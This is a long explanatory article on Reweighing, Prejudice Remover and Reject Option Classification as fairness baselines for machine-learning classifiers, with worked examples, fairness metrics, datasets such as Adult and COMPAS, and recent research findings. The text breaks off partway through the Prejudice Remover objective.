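# Reweighing, Prejudice Remover and Reject Option Classification as Baselines for Bias Mitigation in Machine Learning

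## The problem the three methods were built to solve

Reweighing, Prejudice Remover and Reject Option Classification are three methods, published between 2009 and 2012, for reducing bias in machine-learning classifiers. Banks, employers and courts use these programs to help decide whom to lend to, hire or release. Each method makes a classifier's favourable decisions depend less on a feature such as sex or race, but the classifier usually loses some accuracy. The three are now standard baselines for newer methods, and all are included in AIF360, the open-source toolkit that Bellamy, Dey and colleagues at IBM presented in *AI Fairness 360* (2018).

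### Labels, features and a protected attribute

The three methods were built for binary classification. Each record describes one person with ordinary features X, a protected attribute S on which decisions should not depend, and a label Y. The label is + for the outcome the person would want and − for the other. A learning algorithm uses many such records to train a classifier, which predicts labels for new people. Most classifiers compute a score, the estimated probability that a person's label is +, and predict + for everyone whose score is above a decision threshold, often 0.5.

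Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, use an example with ten job applicants, five men and five women. Each record holds the applicant's sex, ethnicity, highest degree and job type, and the employer's decision. The employer accepted four of the men and two of the women. The base rate, the share of a group whose recorded label is favourable, is therefore 80% for men (the advantaged group) and 40% for women (the disadvantaged group). A classifier trained on these decisions will probably learn the gap.

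Whether the gap is an error in the data depends on where the labels came from. In one of Kamiran and Calders's scenarios, an employment bureau trains a model on its past placements, but companies filling senior posts have favoured white men for years, so the labels are a poor guide to who would do the job well. In another, a bank cannot observe which mortgage applicants could count on their families if they lost their jobs, but suppose that family support correlates with ethnicity. The repayment records are correct, and a model that takes ethnicity into account will predict repayment better. Using ethnicity this way is illegal, so the bank has to give up predictive information.

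### Three measures of disparity

Suppose a classifier makes predictions for 200 new applicants, 100 of each sex, with the same base rates as before. The invented counts below compare its predictions with the true labels.

| | Men, predicted + | Men, predicted − | Women, predicted + | Women, predicted − |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label + | 72 | 8 | 28 | 12 |
| Label − | 10 | 10 | 6 | 54 |

The statistical parity difference is the advantaged group's rate of favourable predictions minus the disadvantaged group's. The classifier accepts 82 of the 100 men and 34 of the 100 women, so the difference is 0.82 − 0.34 = 0.48. Kamiran and Calders call this "discrimination", and other early papers call it the Calders-Verwer score. AIF360 subtracts in the opposite order, so it would report −0.48.

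The equal opportunity difference is the gap between the groups in the true positive rate, which is the share of people with true label + whom the classifier also labels +. The rate is 72/80 = 0.90 for men and 28/40 = 0.70 for women, so the difference is 0.20. A suitable woman therefore has a 30% chance of rejection, compared with 10% for a suitable man.

The average odds difference also includes the false positive rate, the share of truly negative cases that the classifier wrongly predicts positive. This rate is 10/20 = 0.50 for men and 6/60 = 0.10 for women, a gap of 0.40. The measure is the mean of the two gaps, (0.20 + 0.40)/2 = 0.30. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula in which both gaps keep their signs, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel. A value of zero therefore does not guarantee that the error rates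 match.

Accuracy would have revealed none of this. The classifier is right about 82 of the men and 82 of the women.

The measures also differ in how much they rely on the labels being correct. A classifier that reproduced every label in the table would have an equal opportunity difference and an average odds difference of zero, but a statistical parity difference of 0.40, the gap in the base rates. This may be acceptable to someone who believes the labels, but not to anyone who suspects that the employer favoured men, because both error-based measures treat the employer's past decisions as correct. Statistical parity avoids this problem because it doesn't use the labels, but for the same reason a classifier could choose the best men and an equal proportion of women at random and still score zero.

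### The datasets

Researchers have mostly computed these measures on a few public datasets. One is *Adult* (1996), also known as Census Income, from the UCI Machine Learning Repository. It contains 48,842 records from 1994 US census data, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. High income is the favourable label, and the protected attribute is sex or race.

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) classifies 1,000 people as good or bad credit risks, with sex or age as the protected attribute. The repository's corrected version, *South German Credit* (2019), dates the loans to 1973–1975 and shows that single men share a code with women who are not single, so the data can't be used to determine a borrower's sex.

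The COMPAS dataset is named after a commercial program that rates how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. It contains records of people the program scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Fairness researchers use these records to train their own classifiers to predict re-arrest within two years, with no re-arrest as the favourable label and race or sex as the protected attribute.

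*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the ProPublica investigation that produced the dataset, gives the counts needed for the same calculations on COMPAS's own ratings. COMPAS rated 65% of white defendants and 41% of Black defendants as low risk, a statistical parity difference of 0.24. Among defendants who were not arrested again, 77% of white and 55% of Black defendants had received a low rating, so the equal opportunity difference is 0.21. Among those who were arrested again, the shares were 48% and 28%, so the average odds difference is also 0.21.

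### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

The obvious remedy is to delete the column that records sex or race before training, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of removing gender and ethnicity from résumés. Kamiran and Calders tested the idea by training a decision tree, which classifies cases through a sequence of simple questions, on four datasets with and without the protected attribute. The figures are statistical parity differences in percentage points.

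| Dataset | With S | Without S |
|---|---|---|
| Census Income (Adult) | 16.48 | 16.65 |
| German Credit | 11.09 | 9.32 |
| Communities and Crimes | 40.14 | 38.07 |
| Dutch 2001 census | 34.91 | 17.92 |

On Census Income, deleting the sex attribute raised the disparity slightly. On the Dutch census, where the task is to predict who holds a prestigious occupation, it cut the disparity by about half, but a gap of nearly 18 points remained.

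The result depends on the type of classifier too. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) recounts Calders and Verwer's earlier analysis of the Adult data with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the features as independent of one another once the label is fixed. The gap between men and women was 0.19 in the recorded labels but about 0.34 in the classifier's predictions, and it was still 0.28 when the sex column was left out. Kamishima and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to the tendency of learning algorithms to discard rare patterns when they generalise, since women with high incomes made up only about 4% of the records.

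The disparity persists because other features, known as proxies, stand in for the missing one. In the Adult data, one such feature is the "relationship" column, whose values include "Husband" and "Wife". Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, tested for any single value of a feature that concentrates members of one group, and the test flagged "Husband" as a proxy for male and "Wife" as a proxy for female. A model without the sex column can still infer sex from the relationship column for every married couple in the file.

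Other proxies are looser. An address, for example, carries information about race where people of one race live mostly in one area. Kamishima and colleagues call the result a red-lining effect, after the old practice of drawing red lines on maps around neighbourhoods with many minority residents. Proxies can also be spread over several columns. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) contrasts a name on a résumé, which may reveal gender by itself, with a browsing history, whose entries reveal it only in combination.

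A small model from Kamishima and colleagues shows why no amount of care with the S column can fix this. Let all three variables be numbers, with

Y = X + ε₁ and S = X + ε₂,

where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent random noise. Here Y is the model's decision, and S appears nowhere in its formula. Among people with the same X, knowing S tells an observer nothing more about Y. Across the whole population, though, Y and S both follow X, and if the noise is small they are highly correlated. Deleting S secures independence between the decision and S for people who share the same X. Equal rates of favourable outcomes require independence in the population as a whole, which is a stronger condition.

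Many proxies are also useful for legitimate reasons, so deleting them along with the sensitive attribute can make predictions less accurate. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank that predicts loan defaults and holds postcodes that correlate with racial origin. It cites the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who argue that withholding such variables often removes criteria that are justifiably relevant to the decision. In experiments on Census Income, Kamiran and Calders deleted sex, then the feature most correlated with it, then the next, and accuracy typically fell along with the disparity.

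Sharma measured how much a model's performance drops when one column is deleted, using newer census data from California. The test flagged educational attainment as a proxy for one racial category, because that group was overrepresented among people without a high-school diploma. Removing education from an income model lowered its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, from 0.896 to 0.887. That loss is small, but it comes from deleting one column, and removing every proxy would mean deleting many.

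Even finding the proxies is hard. A rare value can strongly indicate group membership but have little effect on an average measure such as correlation. In one of Sharma's simulations, 20% of the population belonged to the group and only 1% had a certain value of a feature. About three-quarters of the people with that value were group members, yet the correlation between the feature and membership was just 0.16. A firm that screened its columns by correlation could easily miss this proxy.

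Deleting the sensitive attribute may not satisfy the law either. Kamiran and Calders point to Australia's Sex Discrimination Act of 1984, which also covers less favourable treatment because of "a characteristic that appertains generally to persons of the sex".

### Three places to intervene

If deleting columns leaves much of the disparity in place, something else in the process has to change, and the protected attribute is needed to guide that change. Mitigation methods are usually classified by the stage at which they make the change, and Bellamy and colleagues follow this classification in AIF360. Pre-processing methods alter the data before a model is trained. Reweighing is one of these, because it changes how much each training example counts. In-processing methods alter the training procedure, as Prejudice Remover does by adding a term to the objective that the algorithm optimises.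 Post-processing methods leave the trained model alone and alter its predictions. Reject Option classification is a post-processing method that works on the least certain predictions.

The choice of stage often depends on access. A bank that holds its own loan records and trains its own model can intervene at any stage, but one that buys a closed model from a vendor can only adjust its outputs. Methods at different stages also need the protected attribute at different times. Kamiran and Calders preferred to use it only during learning. They thought it contradictory to use a person's sex in a decision that was not supposed to depend on it, and they worried that a firm that did so could be legally liable.

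Researchers have done a good deal of work on all three stages. Of the 341 publications that Hort and colleagues collected, 123 used pre-processing, 212 in-processing and 56 post-processing, with some counted more than once because they combined stages.

### What a baseline is for

An experiment on any of these methods needs a comparison, and the simplest is the unmitigated model, the same classifier trained with no fairness intervention. Kamiran and Calders ran one to measure how much their methods reduced disparity and how much accuracy was lost. They also ran the deletion approach, since a method that does no better than dropping a few columns is hardly worth using. FAccT's *De-biasing Classifiers with Themis-ml*, a tutorial for another fairness library, uses the same design. It compares Reject Option classification with a logistic regression trained on every column and a second one trained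 without the protected attributes.

Once a field has working methods, a new method has to be compared with them, not only with the unmitigated model. Researchers therefore run an existing method as a baseline, on the same data and with the same measures, to find out whether the new one is an improvement. Suppose a new algorithm cuts the hiring classifier's statistical parity difference from 0.48 to 0.10 and loses three points of accuracy. That looks like a success against the unmitigated model, but if Reweighing reaches 0.10 on the same applicants and loses one point, the employer has no reason to choose the new algorithm.

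## Reweighing: unequal weights for training examples, from 2009 to now

Reweighing changes how much each training record counts when a classifier learns, without altering the record or its label. Toon Calders, Faisal Kamiran and Mykola Pechenizkiy proposed the method in a 2009 workshop paper, *Building Classifiers with Independency Constraints*. Kamiran and Calders compared it with several related methods in their longer article, published online in December 2011 and in print in 2012. Later researchers usually take the formula from that article.

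### Four weights from four counts

With a binary protected attribute S and a binary label, every record falls into one of four cells, such as accepted women or rejected men. All records in a cell get the same weight:

W(s, c) = P(s) P(c) / P(s, c)

P(s) is the share of records that belong to group s, P(c) is the share with label c, and P(s, c) is the share with both. The numerator is the share the cell would have if group and label were statistically independent, and the denominator is the share it actually has. A cell with fewer records than it would have under independence gets a weight above 1, and a cell with more gets a weight below 1.

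In the example of the ten job applicants, half are women and the employer accepted six of the ten. If acceptance were independent of sex, 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the records would be accepted women. The actual share is 20%, so each accepted woman gets a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. The same calculation gives the weights for accepted men, rejected women and rejected men.

| | Records | Expected under independence | Weight | Weighted total |
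|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, accepted | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Men, accepted | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, rejected | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

By weight, the employer accepts 60% of women and 60% of men, compared with 40% and 80% by head count. Reweighing equalizes the groups' acceptance rates in any dataset. In a dataset of n records, a cell contains n × P(s, c) records, and multiplying by the weight gives n × P(s) × P(c). The weighted share of label c is therefore P(c) in every group. Reweighing also preserves the relative sizes of the groups and the overall acceptance rate.

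Naive Bayes and decision trees work from counts, so with these weights they count each accepted woman as one and a half people. Other learners minimise a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are, and they multiply each record's loss by its weight. A mistake about the one rejected man then adds as much to the loss as mistakes about all three rejected women combined. Everything the classifier learns about rejected men also comes from that one record with a double weight, which is a risk whenever a cell is small.

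### Why equal weighted rates do not guarantee equal predictions

Kamiran and Calders expected a classifier trained on data without a gap to have a smaller gap in its own predictions, but they did not promise that the gap would vanish. Their example of ten job applicants shows why it may not. The employer accepted all four applicants for board jobs, three of whom were men, and rejected all three applicants for education jobs, who were women. In healthcare, it accepted one man and one woman and rejected one man.

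A simple classifier that looks only at job type and predicts the outcome with the greater total weight accepts board and healthcare applicants and rejects education applicants. It accepts healthcare applicants because the two who were accepted in the data weigh 0.75 + 1.5 = 2.25 together, while the one who was rejected weighs 2. It accepts all five men and two of the five women, a gap of 60 percentage points, and would make the same predictions without weights. The weights removed the overall link between sex and outcome, but job type still differs by sex and still predicts the outcome.

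The problem is different for a more flexible classifier, which reproduces the employer's gap if it learns all ten labels perfectly. It accepts 60% of each sex when people are counted by weight, but each person counts equally in the actual decisions. The same is true for new applicants, because they aren't reweighed either.

The weights can, however, equalise something other than acceptance rates. Xi and Yu (2025), in *FairReweighing*, proved a result for the case where the other features X have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same label, so that P(x | s, c) = P(x | c). After weighting, the share of records with features x, group s and label c is

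P(x, s, c) W(s, c) = P(s) P(c) P(x | s, c) = P(s) P(c) P(x | c) = P(s) P(x, c).

The group now appears only in the factor P(s), so it carries no information about the label. A model that learns these proportions therefore predicts from x alone. People with the same label have the same mix of features in both groups, so the model has the same true positive and false positive rates in both, and its average odds difference on the training data is zero.

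A model with the same true and false positive rates in both groups usually still has a nonzero statistical parity difference. Suppose the true positive rate is 90% and the false positive rate is 20% in both groups, with base rates of 80% for men and 40% for women. The model accepts 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% of men and 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 48% of women. This 28-point gap is smaller than the 40-point gap in base rates, but it can't reach zero while the base rates differ and the model is better than chance.

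Xi and Yu's condition is strong. The ten applicants don't meet it, because the rejected women all applied for education and the rejected man applied for healthcare. Still, when Xi and Yu tested Reweighing on unweighted test data, the results mostly moved in the predicted direction. On a heart disease dataset with sex as the protected attribute, the equal opportunity difference fell from 0.120 to 0.010, and accuracy fell from 82.8% to 80.7%. On German Credit, the average odds difference fell from 0.071 to 0.004, though the equal opportunity difference, already small, rose from 0.021 to 0.031.

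### Massaging and sampling

Kamiran and Calders described other ways to remove the same gap from the training data. One of them, massaging, relabels some rejected members of the disadvantaged group as accepted and an equal number of accepted members of the advantaged group as rejected. The number relabeled in each group is the gap multiplied by the sizes of the two groups and divided by the total number of records, which for the ten applicants is 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1.

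Massaging chooses the pair by training a ranker, a model that orders the records by their probability of a favourable label. It then picks the cases nearest the border between acceptance and rejection, in this example a rejected woman with a probability of 40% and an accepted man with a probability of 69%. After the swap, the employer has accepted three people of each sex.

Sampling is for learners that can't take weights. It duplicates records in cells that are too small and drops records from cells that are too large, until each cell reaches the size that independence would predict. If the disadvantaged group has 8 people accepted and 12 rejected, and the advantaged group has 12 accepted and 8 rejected, all four cells end up with 10. Uniform sampling picks the records at random. Preferential sampling uses a ranker, as massaging does, and duplicates or drops borderline cases first, on the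 theory that bias most often decides the outcome for people near the border.

### The Census Income experiment

Kamiran and Calders tested these methods on Census Income with sex as the protected attribute. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests a classifier on each part after training it on the other nine. They changed only the training parts, so they always tested on unaltered data. They combined five treatments (Reweighing, the two kinds of sampling, and massaging with two rankers) with five learners: naive Bayes, a decision tree, and three nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a person according to the labels of the 1, 3 or 7 most similar people in the training data.

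Preferential sampling produced the largest reductions reported in the article's text. It cut the disparity from 17.93 points to 0.11 with the seven-neighbour classifier, and from 16.48 to 3.32 with the decision tree. The decision tree's accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%, which is a bigger loss than it looks because predicting a low income for everyone would already be right about 76% of the time.

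Kamiran and Calders report Reweighing's results only as points on charts. They conclude that it keeps accuracy high, but that Reweighing and uniform sampling achieve a worse trade-off between accuracy and disparity than massaging. Massaging and preferential sampling, which have the best trade-offs on the chart, concentrate their changes on borderline cases, where a change is least likely to contradict the other features. Reweighing probably does worse because it gives every record in a cell the same weight, whether the record is borderline or clear-cut.

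Almost every combination did better than deleting the sex column and the features most correlated with it. Results were similar on the Dutch census and Communities and Crimes data, where disparity fell substantially with little loss of accuracy.

The treatments worked best with unstable learners, such as decision trees, whose predictions change a lot when the training data change a little. Kamiran and Calders checked this by using massaging with nearest-neighbour classifiers and varying the number of neighbours from 1 to 19. Adding neighbours makes the classifier more stable, and it raised both the accuracy and the remaining disparity. A Reweighing result obtained with one learner may therefore not carry over to another.

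### No setting to adjust

Reweighing has no parameters. The four counts determine the four weights, so the method is easy to run correctly, and two researchers with the same training data will compute the same weights. But a bank can't adjust it to accept a smaller reduction in disparity for a smaller loss of accuracy, or to reduce disparity further if the remaining gap is still too large. For a given learner, Reweighing yields one point on the plot of accuracy against disparity, while a method with an adjustable setting yields a curve.

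Adding a setting to Reweighing would not be difficult. Engineers who use weights to help rare classes often raise those weights to a power between 0 and 1, chosen by experiment, and doing the same with Reweighing's weights would move them closer to 1. But the result would be a variant of the method Kamiran and Calders published, and a comparison should describe it as one.

Reweighing needs a learner that accepts weights; if the learner doesn't, sampling can be used instead. The method requires the protected attribute for every training record but, as Kamiran and Calders intended, not for people classified later. They also restricted it to one binary attribute. The formula still works with two attributes, such as sex and race, if each combination counts as a group, but every added binary attribute doubles the number of cells. Some cells will hold very few people and may get extreme weights.

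### Weights in neural networks

Example weights matter when a model can't avoid making errors, because they determine which errors count most. A straight line can't pass through every point of a curve, so the weights determine where it fits well. A large neural network can often fit every training label, which leaves no training errors to trade off against each other.

In theory, the weights may stop mattering altogether once a model classifies every training record correctly. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, keeps falling as the model assigns higher probabilities to the correct labels. Further training therefore keeps enlarging the model's parameters, and the records closest to the boundary between the classes come to dominate the loss. For linear models, Soudry and colleagues proved that the boundary then moves towards the one with the widest margin between the classes, which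 depends on where the records lie and not on their weights.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether realistic networks behave this way. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 cat and 5,000 dog pictures, using 17 weightings from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had disappeared. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 weightings led to the same label, about as much agreement as among networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%). Randomly flipping 5% of the training labels made little difference to this result.

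The weights' effect fades slowly. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, the most extreme weightings took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, while engineers normally stop after three or four. At ordinary training lengths the weights may therefore still have some effect, but how much depends on when training stops. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored part of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.

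Removing records, unlike weighting them, changed the finished network's predictions. This suggests that dropping records, as Kamiran and Calders's sampling methods do, might keep some of its effect where weights lose theirs. Those methods also duplicate records, but that is just another way of weighting them.

Theorists have since explained most of this. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal account of why the effect fades. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) pointed out that earlier work had shown the failure only for losses with an exponential tail, such as cross-entropy, so other losses may behave differently.

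*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extended the negative result to a broad family of methods, including some that update the weights during training. In very wide networks, none of them improves on unweighted training. Regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to make the network fit its training data noticeably worse.

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain why weighting helps early in training. They trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. With ordinary training, the network told the two common digits apart by step 40 and the two rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional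 to its strength in the label data. That strength is greater for common classes by a factor equal to the square root of the imbalance, or about 3.2 for a ratio of 10 to 1. Weights based on the square root of class frequency cancel this difference, though training ends at the same solution with or without them.

These experiments weighted classes, while Reweighing weights combinations of group and label, but the argument doesn't depend on how the weights are chosen. A network that fits every label reproduces the recorded gap on its training data, as the perfect classifier did with the ten applicants. A weak result for Reweighing on such a network may be due more to the length of training than to the method.

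The weights still work in much fairness research, which uses tables of a few thousand rows and models too small to fit them perfectly. According to *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), earlier studies found that larger models respond less to loss weights than smaller ones. In *IFFair*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a method similar to Reweighing on a small neural network, using weights of 1/P(s, c), which give all four cells the same total weight. On COMPAS, the statistical parity difference fell from 0.160 to 0.037 and accuracy fell from 62.0% to 59.2%. On Adult, the difference rose slightly, from 0.193 to 0.202, so the weights changed the network's predictions but did not always bring them closer to parity.

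There is little evidence for Reweighing itself in large networks. Xi and Yu tested their generalisation of it on a large image network that rated the attractiveness of faces, but the network trained without example weights showed so little disparity that the test was largely inconclusive.

### Who pays for the smaller gap

Where the weights do work, they move errors from one group to another. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to measure who gains and who loses. Its examples are medical. A positive label means a person has a condition, and a positive prediction is favourable because it leads to care. The main harm is a missed case, in which the model predicts negative for a person who has the condition.

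Ionescu and colleagues simulated two groups, A and B, under six conditions. Group A made up either 20% or 50% of the population, and its base rate was about 7%, 10% or 13.5%, while group B's was always 10%. Each condition had 3,000 simulated datasets of 10,000 people, each split into 7,000 for training and 3,000 for testing. The models could use group membership and three features unrelated to it. They trained each model on the same data with and without Kamiran and Calders's weights, and predicted positive whenever the score was above 0.5.

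The weights changed almost nothing when the base rates were equal, but they narrowed the gaps when the rates differed. When group A was a minority with the higher base rate, Reweighing only halved the statistical parity difference for logistic regression, from 4.1 points to 2.1, although it is supposed to remove that difference. The gap in the share of missed cases narrowed more, from 10.3 points to 2.1.

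About three-quarters of that second improvement came from worse results for group A, whose share of missed cases rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members. The rest came from better detection in group B. The loss to the group with the higher base rate depended on that group's size.

| Size of the group with the higher base rate | Rise in share of missed cases (points) | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members | Part of the narrowing due to this rise |
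|---|---|---|---|
| Minority (20%) | 6.1 | 82 | 74% |
| Half the population | 3.6 to 5.3 | 48 to 53 | 42% |
| Majority (80%) | 2.0 | 20 | 15% |

In a large sample, the weights multiply the odds of a positive label in each group by W(s, +)/W(s, −), which equals the overall odds divided by the group's own odds. For the women among the ten applicants this is 1.5/0.67 = 2.25, and for the men 0.75/2 = 0.375. A correctly specified logistic regression that includes group membership therefore shifts the logarithm of the odds by the same amount for everyone in a group. Each group moves towards the overall base rate, which the majority largely determines, so the majority moves little and the minority covers most of the gap between them.

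In the simulations, the shift for the group with the higher base rate was −0.26 when it was a minority and −0.07 when it was a majority. The score of a patient in the minority would drop from 0.55 to about 0.48, below the threshold, and the model would miss the condition if the patient had it.

The same arithmetic helps a minority with a lower base rate. When group A's base rate was 7%, the share of its cases that were missed fell by 11.2 points, or about 78 fewer missed cases per 10,000 members, while the majority's share rose by 2.0 points. In both situations the total number of missed cases hardly changes. When the minority has the higher base rate, a population of 10,000 has about 16 more missed cases in group A and about 17 fewer in group B.

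This is why the problem did not show up in overall accuracy, which changed by less than 0.1 points in every condition and for all six classifiers that Ionescu and colleagues tried: two versions of logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest and gradient boosting (which both combine many decision trees), and a small neural network. For the minority with the higher base rate, missed cases rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points across the six classifiers, and by 5.8 points with the neural network. The decision tree did worst in one respect, because its gap in missed cases was only 0.3 points without weights and Reweighing created a gap of 4.3 points in the opposite direction.

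All of this assumes that the labels are accurate, as they are by design in a simulation. Ionescu and colleagues use postpartum depression to show why this matters. If a minority really has a higher rate of the condition and doctors record it correctly, Reweighing lowers the group's scores and the model misses more of the group's patients. But members of ethnic and racial minorities are less likely to be screened for the condition. If their cases go unrecorded, the base rate in the data will be too low, and Reweighing will raise the group's scores and may correct part of the error.

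The weights depend only on the recorded counts, so they are the same whether a difference is real or a recording error. Someone has to use information from outside the data to judge which it is. Ionescu and colleagues recommend checking group sizes, base rates and each group's error rates before and after reweighing.

The simulations also leave out proxies, which are features correlated with a person's group. The models had the group itself as an input, but many real models don't and would have to respond to the weights through proxies. The exact figures may not carry over to those models, and Ionescu and colleagues didn't test real data or thresholds other than 0.5.

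### Choosing the weights differently

Three methods from 2025 still weight records but change how the weights are chosen or where they apply. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) replaces Reweighing's formula with a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection. The search starts with 20 random sets of weights, each containing a weight between 0 and 2 for every combination of group and label, and trains a model with each set. It keeps the sets whose models have the best accuracy and fairness, mixes and slightly alters them, and repeats this for 50 generations. A full search tries 1,000 sets, while Reweighing computes one.

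They compared evolved weights, Kamiran and Calders's weights and equal weights on eleven datasets, all with a random forest. For each method they plotted every model's error against its unfairness and measured the hypervolume, the area of the plot that the method's best models cover. Evolved weights beat both alternatives on ten of the eleven datasets when they measured accuracy and parity, but on only two when they replaced parity with a measure of how far any group's share of missed cases differs from the average. Kamiran and Calders's weights did not differ clearly from equal weights on either fairness measure.

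This comparison puts Reweighing at a disadvantage. Its 1,000 models all used the same weights and differed only in their random seeds, so they clustered around one trade-off. The genetic algorithm tried many weightings and could spread its models across the plot, which raises hypervolume. Saini and colleagues also chose each method's best models by their scores on the test data, which favours the method with the most varied candidates. The result is stronger evidence that it helps to have a range of trade-offs to choose from than that the 2009 formula is at fault.

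IFFair gives every record its own weight. It uses influence functions to estimate, without retraining, how a trained model's errors on each group would change if one record were missing. Records that help the advantaged group at the expense of the disadvantaged one get weights below 1. Unlike Reweighing, IFFair lets users control the trade-off between fairness and performance, with two settings that limit how much fairness to gain and how much performance to give up.

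On the small neural network, IFFair cut the statistical parity difference on COMPAS from 0.160 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 62.0% to 61.7%. The 1/P(s, c) weights removed more of the disparity but lowered accuracy more. Yang and colleagues did not test Kamiran and Calders's own formula, so we can't tell from their tables whether IFFair improves on Reweighing.

Xi and Yu extended the method to regression, where the model predicts a quantity, such as a crime rate or a student's grades. The original formula fails for regression because it depends on counting, and an exact value may occur only once in the data. Their method, FairReweighing, keeps the formula but replaces the counts with estimated densities, which measure how crowded the data are around a value. One version counts the records within a fixed distance, and the other adds up small bell curves, one centred on each record.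 The protected attribute can also be a quantity, such as age. With binary groups and labels, FairReweighing gave exactly the same results as Reweighing.

Xi and Yu measured fairness with a ratio that equals 1 when a prediction gives no information about a person's group beyond what the true value already gives. With linear regression on the Communities and Crimes data, the version of FairReweighing that counts neighbours lowered the ratio from 1.58 to 1.10, while the share of the variation in crime rates that the model explained fell from 63% to 56%. For law students' first-year grades, the ratio fell from 1.24 to 1.03 and the explained share rose from 53% to 54%. FairReweighing beat three earlier methods on this ratio, but Xi and Yu acknowledge that none of the three was designed to improve it.

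## Prejudice Remover: a penalty on dependence during training, from 2011 to now

Prejudice Remover adds a penalty to the loss that a classifier minimises, and the penalty grows as the predictions become more dependent on the protected attribute. The penalty strength, η, sets the penalty's weight. Varying it produces a trade-off curve, whereas Reweighing gives a single point. Toshihiro Kamishima, Shotaro Akaho and Jun Sakuma presented a first version at a workshop in 2011. Their 2012 paper with Hideki Asoh gives the version that later researchers use.

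### Three causes of unfairness

Kamishima and colleagues name three causes of unfair predictions: prejudice, underestimation and negative legacy.

Prejudice is a statistical dependence on the protected attribute S, and it takes three forms. In direct prejudice, the model uses S as an input, so two people who differ only in S can get different predictions. Deleting the S column removes it. Indirect prejudice is any dependence between the predictions and S in the population as a whole, including dependence through proxies. Latent prejudice is a dependence between S and the other features that doesn't make the predictions depend on S. Suppose a feature is the sum of two unrelated parts, and the decision depends on one part while S depends on the other. The decision is then independent of S, but the model has still trained on information about S, which some regulations might forbid. Kamishima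 and colleagues think such regulations are rare.

Underestimation occurs when a learner has too few records. A model that would be fair with unlimited data can then make predictions that are less fair than the data it learned from.

Negative legacy is unfairness in the data. A bank that turned away minority applicants without assessing them has few records of them, and if it refused applicants it should have approved, their labels are wrong. Such unfairness is hard to detect from the data alone, although a small set of fairly labelled records might help to correct it.

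Prejudice Remover addresses only indirect prejudice. It moves the predictions towards statistical parity and makes no attempt to work out which labels are wrong.

### Mutual information as a measure of dependence

To penalise dependence, the method needs a number for it. Kamishima and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable tells an observer about another. They call the mutual information between the prediction Y and the protected attribute S the prejudice index:

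PI = Σ P(y, s) ln [P(y, s) / (P(y) P(s))]

With two groups and two outcomes, the sum has four terms. Each fraction divides the share of people in a cell by the share that independence would give, so it is the reciprocal of Reweighing's weight. If predictions and group are independent, every fraction equals 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the index is 0. Otherwise the index is positive. For two equal groups, its maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69, which occurs when the prediction fully determines a person's group.

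If a classifier gives the five men in the earlier example of ten job applicants an average score of 0.8 and the five women an average of 0.4, the overall average is 0.6.

| | P(y, s) | P(y) P(s) | Logarithm of the ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, + | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.288 | 0.1151 |
| Men, − | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.693 | −0.0693 |
| Women, + | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.405 | −0.0811 |
| Women, − | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.405 | 0.1216 |

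The contributions add up to 0.0863. If the averages were 0.7 and 0.5 instead, the index would be 0.0210. Halving the gap removes about three-quarters of the index, so the penalty puts much less pressure on small gaps than on large ones.

### The objective, term by term

Kamishima and colleagues applied the idea to logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. They used a separate list of weights, w_s, for each group. Training minimises

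−Σ ln M(yᵢ | xᵢ, sᵢ) + η R + (λ/2) Σ ‖w_s‖²

The first term is the negative log-likelihood, the ordinary loss for logistic regression. M(yᵢ | xᵢ, sᵢ) is the probability that the model assigns to the label person i actually has. If a man has a score of 0.8, he adds −ln 0.8 = 0.22 to the loss if the employer accepted him and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if it did not. The last term is L2 regularisation, and λ sets its strength. (The paper's later version of the formula lacks the minus sign at the start. This must be a misprint, since minimising that version would reward wrong predictions.)

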